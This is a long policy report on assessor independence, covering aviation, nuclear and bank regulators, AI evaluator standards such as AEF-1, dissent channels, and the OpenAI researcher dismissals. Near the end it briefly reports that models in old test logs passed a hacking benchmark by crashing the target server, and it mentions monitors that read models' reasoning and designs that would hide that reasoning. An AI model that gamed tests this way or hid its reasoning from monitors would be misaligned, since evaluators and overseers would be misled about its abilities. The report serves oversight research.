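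Two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor showed that the nose was too high. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) includes a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several of these employees knew a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, which Boeing itself regarded as potentially catastrophic, and that none of them told the FAA. A 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries had separately found signs of undue pressure on these employees' unit during the MAX programme.

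Delegation was only part of the problem, because a company can also mislead assessors it doesn't employ if it controls what they see. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. The group's members were government employees with no stake in Boeing, but they reached a wrong conclusion because Boeing withheld information from them.

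Congress kept delegation but added protections in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a large manufacturer picks for this work and assign its own advisers to them. It's illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their decisions, for example by harassing them or giving them conflicting duties, and the FAA can impose fines. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that left fewer openings for interference. It also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. This was more than three years after the law passed and five years after the second crash, and the FAA had been watching Boeing closely. As long as the company sets the salary,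 enforcing a ban on interference means proving each act of pressure separately, and it's very hard to prove that an unusually small pay rise was retaliation.

Many AI safety evaluations are similarly run by the developer's own employees, and no regulator even approves those people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that companies run internal audit teams with some freedom from the product staff, but doesn't count such teams as independent.

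### Inspectors who live with the company

A regulator can also place its own staff inside the company permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began doing this in 1978 and extended it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They have desks there, can walk into the control room unannounced, and see how staff behave on an ordinary night shift. Bank regulators did the same at the largest American banks, where teams of examiners spent years in one bank's offices.

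Inspectors can come to see the organization they inspect as its staff do. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report, confidential at the time, described a culture of deference to the banks and to superiors. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The New York Fed then hired outside specialists, including Carmen Segarra, who concluded that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The Fed denied that her refusal was the reason. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, so no court decided who was right.

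Regulators mostly fight this with time limits. The NRC has long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, and it forbids its staff to own shares in the companies it regulates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, normally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after five years. Another rule restricts where examiners can work next. In 2004 Senate investigators reported that the lead examiner at Riggs Bank, which had hidden accounts for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, had gone on to work for the bank. Congress then barred senior examiners from taking pay from a bank they had recently supervised until a year after they left government.

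How much rotation helps is uncertain, because nobody has randomly assigned some inspectors to move and others to stay. The best related evidence comes from small and medium-sized American banks, where federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks with more lenient state regulators also failed more often. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and the paper found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Because these differences were between agencies, rotation may help most when the new inspector answers to a different authority.

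Nuclear inspection also shows that pressure can work through a regulator's senior officials instead of its resident inspectors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The resident inspectors had missed years of warning signs. But the NRC's inspector general found that senior officials, who worked far from the plant, had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage, largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

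Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that embedded assessment in AI borrows its basic idea from these inspectors. It leaves out much of the rest of their arrangement. A nuclear inspector works for the government and the plant can't refuse them entry, whereas the assessors inside AI developers work for private organisations that the developer invited. The five conditions for embedding in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter don't cover how long the same people may stay at one company. A limit for individuals would be fairly easy to add, because an organisation such as METR could send different staff every couple of years even if the developer had no other organisation to turn to. Some knowledge of the company's systems would be lost with each change of staff, and the organisation would still need the developer to invite it back.

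### What AI evaluators require of themselves

The main written standard for separation in AI evaluation is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR's staff contributed to the standard, and SecureBio also describes itself as a co-developer. Evaluators therefore wrote the test of their own independence, as accountants did for most of the twentieth century and other professions still do. For that reason, readers should look closely at what the standard leaves out.

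Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the findings. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts using a checklist of specific questions that it can attach to each report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the remaining conditions: enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to decide the scope and methods and how to present the results. In SecureBio's version of the rules, a developer can ask for the removal of confidential business information but can't hide performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio says in its reports whether a redaction affected its conclusions.

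Evaluators can meet the AEF-1 standard with different financial arrangements. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, which charges no fees, uses developers' free model access for its own research and engineering. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and charges nothing for other assessments.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations from their personal wealth. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations, and holds no equity in AI developers. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. No one who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, directly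 or through a spouse or dependent, may evaluate that developer's systems. When Transluce publishes an evaluation of a system, it discloses any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

Transluce discloses much more than most organisations by publishing these shares, and the shares are large. Brundage and colleagues mention that in other fields a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees usually counts as a threat to its independence. Gifts from thousands of individuals would be a weaker threat than fees from one company, but Transluce doesn't say how many donors gave the 32%. The figure also covers only people who were employees when they gave, so it would leave out a donor who had left Anthropic with a large holding of its stock.

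Transluce, which agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI, received far more money from the staff of a rival company than from OpenAI's own staff. If these donations have any influence, they would make a harsh report on OpenAI easier to write. Such a report therefore shouldn't get quite as much extra trust as a finding against the funder's interest normally would. There is no evidence that the donations have affected any of Transluce's work.

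### Europe's independent evaluators

In the European Union, separation is partly a matter of law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signatories promise to use adequately qualified "independent external evaluators" in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

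The code did not say how to judge whether an evaluator is independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a plan by the Commission's AI Office to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The office presented the plan on 15 July 2026 to experts from 19 organisations, chosen largely for their experience of evaluating such models. The experts suggested several changes, including to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Consulting them was sensible, although some presumably expect to be scored themselves.

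An independence score has advantages over a yes-or-no test, because readers could weigh a report from an evaluator with a few minor ties differently from one with many. But the stricter the AI Office is about independence, the fewer evaluators qualify, and the easier it is for a developer to use the exception for those who can't find one by truthfully claiming that it searched and found nobody suitable. The AI Office could prevent this by publishing a list of acceptable evaluators. A developer would then have to explain why each one had turned the work down, which might draw attention to terms that no careful evaluator would accept.

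### The critics of AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 came in two blog posts in late 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the 19-page standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. About a third of the standard's 39 references are to its authors' own work.

The clearest gap concerns past and prospective jobs. The AEF-1 checklist covers evaluators who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, just finished consulting for it or is considering an offer from it can answer no. Bak-Coleman cites two real cases. One of the evaluators in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR truthfully answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Another researcher left OpenAI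 for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures section for the job talks, so METR told its readers about them even though no specific question required it. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would count a job offer as one. But a checklist is needed for evaluators who are less conscientious, or who sincerely believe that an offer isn't affecting them. Research on auditors suggests that this sincere belief is common. Adding recent and prospective jobs to the questions would take almost no effort and would exclude no one.

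Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by one of its competitors. OpenAI could in principle fund and direct an evaluator of Anthropic, and would only have to disclose any stake it held. The AI Evaluator Forum's later letter does rule out evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs, but neither document would bar a minority investment. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took money from Anthropic in 2025, and the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any influence over it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule that could be copied, under which an expert with ties to a rival manufacturer may join discussions of a treatment but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

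#### Donors with shares

The broadest criticism, made by Bak-Coleman, is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, while staff move between all three. AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator to disclose its donors' stakes. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if investors in Shell and BP paid for the organisations that checked oil companies. A similar complaint reached the United Nations in September 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

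The comparison with oil is imperfect because many of these donors give to AI safety out of a belief that the technology is dangerous, and some would welcome an alarming report on a company they own shares in. Others may want evaluators to concentrate on distant catastrophes and leave today's products alone. Bak-Coleman is impatient with warnings of human extinction, which may affect how the network looks from outside, and the posts offer no example of a donor changing a finding. The posts argue that the structure alone undermines public trust in evaluators. METR's own policy uses nearly the same test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, a donor's large stake in the company under evaluation clearly belongs in the report. Evaluators could disclose such stakes for every donor who provides more than a set share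 of their income, as Transluce already does for employees of developers.

#### The fear of losing access

Bak-Coleman still objects that no disclosure form can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Adan and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and in the roles of ten national institutes in three international joint tests. In one joint test, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows that they ran any models. Among the twelve projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access had at most partial independence.

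Adan and her co-authors conclude that independence requires freedom of judgment, the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep working. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so it covers the first and much of the second but not the third, which depends on whether the developer invites the evaluator back. They treat a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't take it back during the funded period, but free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. So the money that worries Bak-Coleman most gives an evaluator some protection against the developer, even if it comes from people with stakes in the industry.

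### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

People usually defend loose rules by arguing that strict ones would exclude nearly everybody who understands the systems. The most advanced models exist only inside a few companies, so most people who know how those companies train and monitor them have worked there, and many still own shares. Brundage and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with equity could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage's 47 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whom such a ban would affect, although the paper states that co-authors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

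One proposal is to set stricter rules for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes it. Other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. The proposal also includes cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. Where a long period would rule out too many people, someone who recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

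| Tie to a developer | AEF-1 | Transluce | Brundage and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer controls the evaluator | Not allowed | No funding that gives editorial control | Not allowed |
| Evaluator recently worked there | No specific question | Staff report potential conflicts; no fixed period | Cooling-off period, or a narrow subcontract |
| Evaluator owns its shares | General duty to disclose conflicts | Steps aside if the interest is significant | Lead auditor may not; others disclose |
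| Rival developer has a stake in the evaluator | Disclose | Disclose funding from rivals and their staff | Disclose financial ties |

Letting a former employee work as a subcontractor under a lead auditor seems a reasonable compromise for a small field. The former employee can explain how a company's monitoring logs work without deciding whether the monitoring is good enough. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that a lead auditor could serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice associated with better audits in research on financial auditing. The compromise is weaker when the judgment is technical. If only the former employee understands the logs, the lead auditor will tend to accept their view of what is normal, much as NASA's shuttle managers came to accept falling foam as normal.

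The shortage of evaluators is an argument against banning people, but most of the gaps that Bak-Coleman lists could be closed by requiring evaluators to disclose more. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy, as the auditing research showed, but it at least lets a commissioner or regulator choose someone else for the lead role. The shortage also doesn't justify letting an evaluator negotiate a job with the company during the evaluation, because the evaluator can wait or a colleague can take over without the field losing anyone.

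The difficulty over shares should ease as well. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice, so a ban on holding equity can exclude someone who would gladly sell. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Once its former staff are free to trade, those who want to lead audits of the company can sell their shares first.

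## Do dissent channels change conclusions?

Separation protects an assessor's judgment, but someone else usually makes the decision and can overrule it. NASA's Administrator overruled his chief engineer and his head of safety in 2006, but both had put their objections on record, and he had to answer for the launch. A dissent channel gives people with less seniority a similar opportunity. It is a formal route for recording disagreement with an official conclusion, with protection for the person who uses it. Four questions help in judging one:

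- Does the dissent go on record?
- Must someone with authority answer it?
- Does it reach the people who read the conclusion?
- Is the dissenter safe?

### The aluminium tubes

In September 2002, while the Bush administration was arguing for war with Iraq, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks and finished on 1 October. Its most alarming conclusion was that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

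The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it agreed for other reasons that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both conclusions. It considered artillery rockets a far more likely use for the tubes and saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons.

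Readers of the classified estimate could see all this because a separate box beside the key judgments gave the bureau's name, view and reasons. *National Journal* reported in 2006 that a one-page summary for President Bush had also mentioned the disagreement over the tubes. But the estimate described the majority view as what "most agencies" believed, which gave no extra weight to the agency that knew most about centrifuges.

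On 4 October the CIA released a public paper based on the estimate. It stated that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons", although the bureau had just declined to agree. It also said that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some believe" they were probably for conventional weapons. The paper didn't name the dissenting agencies, so readers couldn't know that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. Congress authorised the war a week later. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but not that his own department's intelligence bureau was among the doubters. The White House declassified the bureau's dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

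The dissenters were right. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee reported that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. It also criticised the public paper for dropping caveats and leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies. On Iraq's drone aircraft, the paper had left out the Air Force's dissent altogether. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, though several Democratic members disputed this. A presidential commission found much the same in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

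Congress's 2004 intelligence reform required the agencies to use alternative analysis, meaning a deliberate search for other explanations of the same evidence. A 2007 directive on analytic standards, revised in 2015, requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and assess plausible alternatives. Thomas Fingar, a senior official in the State Department's bureau in 2002, oversaw analysis across the agencies when the first version came out. In December 2007 the agencies published their key judgments on Iran's nuclear programme, and the public text named the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council as less confident than the rest on one point, as the 2002 paper should have done with the disagreement over the tubes.

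These standards improve the record and what readers learn from it, but nobody can be sure that a fuller public paper would have changed the vote in 2002. Bush apparently knew about the dissent and went ahead. The bureau also had an advantage most dissenters lack, because its analysts answered to the Secretary of State, not to the CIA director responsible for the estimate.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

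Individual diplomats have had their own channel for dissent since 1971. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) promised its American employees a way to disagree on policy that ensures "serious, high-level review and response". Under the long-standing procedure, a message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house strategists, who pass it to the department's top officials and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Anyone who retaliates is subject to discipline. Employees also need no clearance to send a message, because the State Department's (2026) rules for staff who speak on official matters exempt dissent messages from review.

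Few diplomats use the channel. They sent 123 messages in its first four decades, about three a year, and have more recently sent about four or five a year. Some of the best-known messages changed nothing. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, forwarded his staff's protest against US support for Pakistan's military ruler during mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept the policy and had Blood recalled. In 2017 about a thousand employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

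The effect of a July 2021 message from the Kabul embassy is harder to judge. Twenty-three staff warned that Afghanistan could collapse quickly after American troops left and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that he had read and answered the message, and that some of what it proposed was already under way. Kabul fell a month later. When a House committee demanded the text in 2023, Blinken resisted at first, arguing that disclosure would discourage others from writing. His concern was reasonable. Confidentiality makes diplomats safer, but it also means that Congress and the public don't learn of a warning until it is too late to act on it.

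Events since 2025 have made dissent riskier. Early in Trump's second term, the State Department replaced a diversity criterion in its hiring and promotion standards with one on "fidelity", according to Fox News' *Secretary of State Marco Rubio announces new visa restrictions*. A senior official called the change common sense, since diplomats represent the country. That describes the job fairly, but the standard can discourage dissent without mentioning it. Diplomats who don't earn promotion within a set period must leave, so a supervisor who reads a dissent as disloyalty could end a career without formally punishing anyone.

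Diplomats also have less chance of a remedy after a reprisal. In *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*, Heckman (2026) reported in October that the administration had limited the board's power to challenge removals and other personnel decisions, asserting that the Secretary has the final say. A promise against reprisal protects diplomats much less if the head of the department can decide whether a reprisal took place.

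In *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by the diplomats' union AFSA, some respondents said that reports from the field had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Others described political appointees checking on them online. According to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026), the union sent the survey to 6,400 members and got 1,061 replies, about 17%, and a department press adviser dismissed the findings as the work of "disgruntled employees". The union is in open conflict with the administration, and unhappy members were probably more likely to reply, but frightened ones may have been less likely to, so the bias could run either way. The complaints are about ordinary reporting, which matters more than the Dissent Channel because it happens every day.

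One group did use the channel to oppose the closure of the US Agency for International Development, the foreign aid agency that the administration dismantled in 2025. The union later gave ten of them an award, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the union publishes, praised them for challenging decisions that "still threaten" American foreign assistance. That wording implies that the dissent didn't stop the decisions.

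### The nuclear regulator's review panels

The NRC has a more demanding process, partly because its staff disagree about engineering questions, on which a panel can examine the evidence. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a differing professional opinion. A manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel examines the technical issues and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the head of the NRC's staff and can ask the agency to publish the file. Under a separate procedure called non-concurrence, staff asked to approve a document can refuse and attach their reasons before it becomes final. Objecting at this stage helps because managers find it easier to change a draft than to reverse a decision they have defended.

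NRC employees file only a handful of differing opinions a year, and the best-known ones have had mixed results. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to criteria that let plants keep running with some cracked steam generator tubes. It took until 2001 for a panel of the NRC's outside advisers to find merit in several of his concerns, which the agency then added to its research plans. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that it should shut until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The panel that reviewed his objection disagreed. The Associated Press published the objection in August 2014, and the next month the head of the NRC's staff rejected his appeal.

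A dissent channel can work properly and still reject a dissent, since dissenters are often wrong. Peck's argument was reviewed by people who had to address it in writing, a review the Dutch cannabis researcher never got from her director. But NRC staff have doubts about whether it is safe to file a dissent. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that often criticises the NRC, examined the regulator's internal surveys and argued that they showed the kind of reluctance to speak up for which the NRC would criticise a power plant.

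The NRC came under more pressure in 2025. In May Trump ordered it to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A review panel that takes months is hard to fit into a fixed schedule, so managers now have a stronger reason to see a dissent as a delay. It is unclear whether staff have become less willing to file dissents.

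### The dismissals at OpenAI

AI developers have no equivalent of these panels, and staff mostly voice disagreement in meetings, on internal message boards or through people they know. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had argued that AI models should keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can read, because monitors use it to catch misbehaviour. Some newer designs would let models do more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

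The dissent had reached people with authority. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni used an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist to share a link to an outside proposal against such designs. He then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and had complained inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access.

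On 1 September a technology news site published details of how OpenAI's new model, Astra, reasoned. OpenAI investigated the leak, and security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face logs. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak. Greenblatt denies being the source. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

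CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager had told him so in person, without saying which messages were at fault, and that "talking to METR was my job". Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

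OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It gave no details, saying it usually keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

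Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, and OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published. Its internal critics also seem to have had real freedom to speak for a time. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI also agreed publicly with the researchers' main proposal, that preserving readable reasoning needs a commitment from the whole industry. But if the three are right that they never received a written explanation, their colleagues don't know which conversations are safe to have. Wang's colleagues can't learn much from her case either, since OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

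Korbak and Balesni say that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, but the fear would be a reasonable response. It could also mislead people who take the resulting silence as agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that one official conclusion in five is wrong, and that staff who feel safe object to 80% of the wrong conclusions and 10% of the right ones. If nobody objects, the chance that the conclusion is wrong falls from 20% to about 5%. If fear suppresses 90% of those objections, it falls only to about 19%.

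Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research includes some rules of this kind, but it also requires Apollo to tell OpenAI about unplanned contact from staff, which would not help an employee who is nervous about dissenting.

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois law that requires audits of frontier developers, Senate Bill 315, also sets rules on staff reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal process that accepts anonymous reports, and must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter,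 they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The last exception is well designed. The Dutch cannabis researcher's complaints stalled with her superiors, but directors who see all the reports every quarter would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

Illinois's staff-reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies. The firm says they closely follow California's law and that Connecticut has adopted similar rules. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the anonymous process and monthly updates as going beyond California's approach in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but California's law already requires both. New York's law has no such protections.

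The Illinois rules would help less with an evaluation steered towards a particular answer. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee's concern that a test was too easy, or that a report rounds a figure in the wrong direction, would usually not meet that threshold. The employee might have a stronger case under the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the ban exempts statements made in good faith. A dispute over wording, like METR's with Anthropic over "less than two" and "roughly two", would probably not qualify.

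The list of people to whom an employee may safely report is also short. It covers the state emergency agency, the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the issue, but not outside evaluators or journalists. California's law, which was already in force when OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, has a similar list, so talking to METR would not by itself have been a protected report under either law. The rules protect a developer's employees, so an outside assessor who objects to a commissioner's edits can't rely on them.

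Enforcement is weaker in Illinois than in California. The Illinois act sets civil penalties for failures such as skipping the audit or not reporting a safety incident, but not for retaliation. It also creates no right for employees to sue, whereas Californian employees can sue their employer over retaliation and recover their legal fees. An Illinois employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

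### Disagreement among experts

Reprisals are less of a problem for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text.

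The International AI Safety Report records disagreement within its main text instead of in separate dissents. For example, the 2025 edition reports that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. This is much more informative than the UN panel's general remark that no member endorses every point.

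But the report usually doesn't give names or numbers for each view, so "some experts" could mean two people or forty. The CIA's 2002 public paper had the same fault. A short table of how many contributors held each view on the main disputed questions would fix most of this, and contributors could stay anonymous. The writers might reply that a count would invite readers to treat science as a vote. The worry is fair, especially as governments nominated many of the people involved, but "some" and "many" already imply a count that no one can check.

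### Can a channel absorb dissent?

| Route | On record? | Must someone answer? | Reaches readers of the conclusion? | Is the dissenter safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Yes, in the classified text | No | The public read only "some believe" | Largely, as the bureau had its own chain of command |
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Yes | Yes, normally within 60 working days | No | On paper, with weaker remedies since 2026 |
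| NRC differing opinions | Yes | Yes, after a panel review, with an appeal | Only if the file becomes public | On paper, though staff have doubts |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes, inside the company | Monthly updates, but no reasoned reply | No, only officers and directors | Retaliation is illegal, but the act creates no right to sue |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, usually without names | No | Yes | Mostly |

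Critics think such channels can do harm by making an organisation look open while nothing changes. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described this in *The Atlantic* in 1968. George Ball, a senior State Department official, regularly argued against escalating the war in Vietnam. His colleagues listened politely and treated him as the resident doubter. Thomson thought Ball was satisfied because he had spoken up, and the others because they had heard him out, while the war went on. The historian Hannah Gurman has argued that the Dissent Channel itself served partly to contain dissent. In 1970 diplomats' protest to the Secretary of State against the invasion of Cambodia had leaked, and a confidential channel kept the next protest internal.

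The critics are right about these cases, and the low rate of visible success elsewhere fits their view. But formal dissents are a biased sample, because most are objections that had already failed to persuade a manager informally. A channel could also change conclusions without being used, if managers write more carefully because they know someone could file a dissent. The auditors of the Pentagon's test office were similarly unsure how to explain the small number of disputes.

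A recorded dissent can also matter later. The State Department bureau's box on the tubes didn't prevent the war, but investigators could use it to show that the agencies had good reasons for doubt at the time. That made it much harder to argue that everyone had made the same honest mistake. The later analytic standards grew out of those findings.

Dissent seems most likely to be absorbed when the person who needs the conclusion also decides what happens to the dissent, and when nobody outside can see the outcome. The NRC's process limits the first problem by giving the employee a say in the panel. Regulators could limit the second by requiring organisations to publish each year how many dissents they received, how long each answer took and how many led to a change. Illinois requires a developer to tell its directors about staff reports and its responses every quarter, but the act's provisions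 on those reports do not require it to publish even the total.

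## What does publishing methods and results prevent?

Outsiders have mostly learned about pressure on assessors because someone complained, leaked or asked for documents. Publication rules can make outsiders less dependent on luck. A commissioner can promise to publish four things, and each promise blocks a different kind of interference.

| What the commissioner publishes | Pressure it blocks | What remains possible |
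| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and pass mark, before the test | Moving the threshold once the score is in | Setting an easy test openly |
| The method | Quietly dropping awkward samples or switching to a flattering measure | Changing the data |
| The result, whatever it is, by a fixed date | Shelving a report, delaying it or choosing the best of several | Softening the wording |
| The raw evidence | Writing a summary that the evidence doesn't support | Never collecting the awkward evidence |

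Publishing the method behind the World Bank's country rankings did not stop staff from altering China's data. The Dutch justice ministry got the summary of the cannabis study softened, but readers could at least compare it with the data in the same report.

Raw evidence is especially useful in AI evaluation because the same score can mean different things. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's testing centre, described a search of its old test logs for cheating. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one hacking benchmark, the model had succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Anyone who saw only the scores would have taken those runs as evidence of hacking skill.

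### Publishing the best of several

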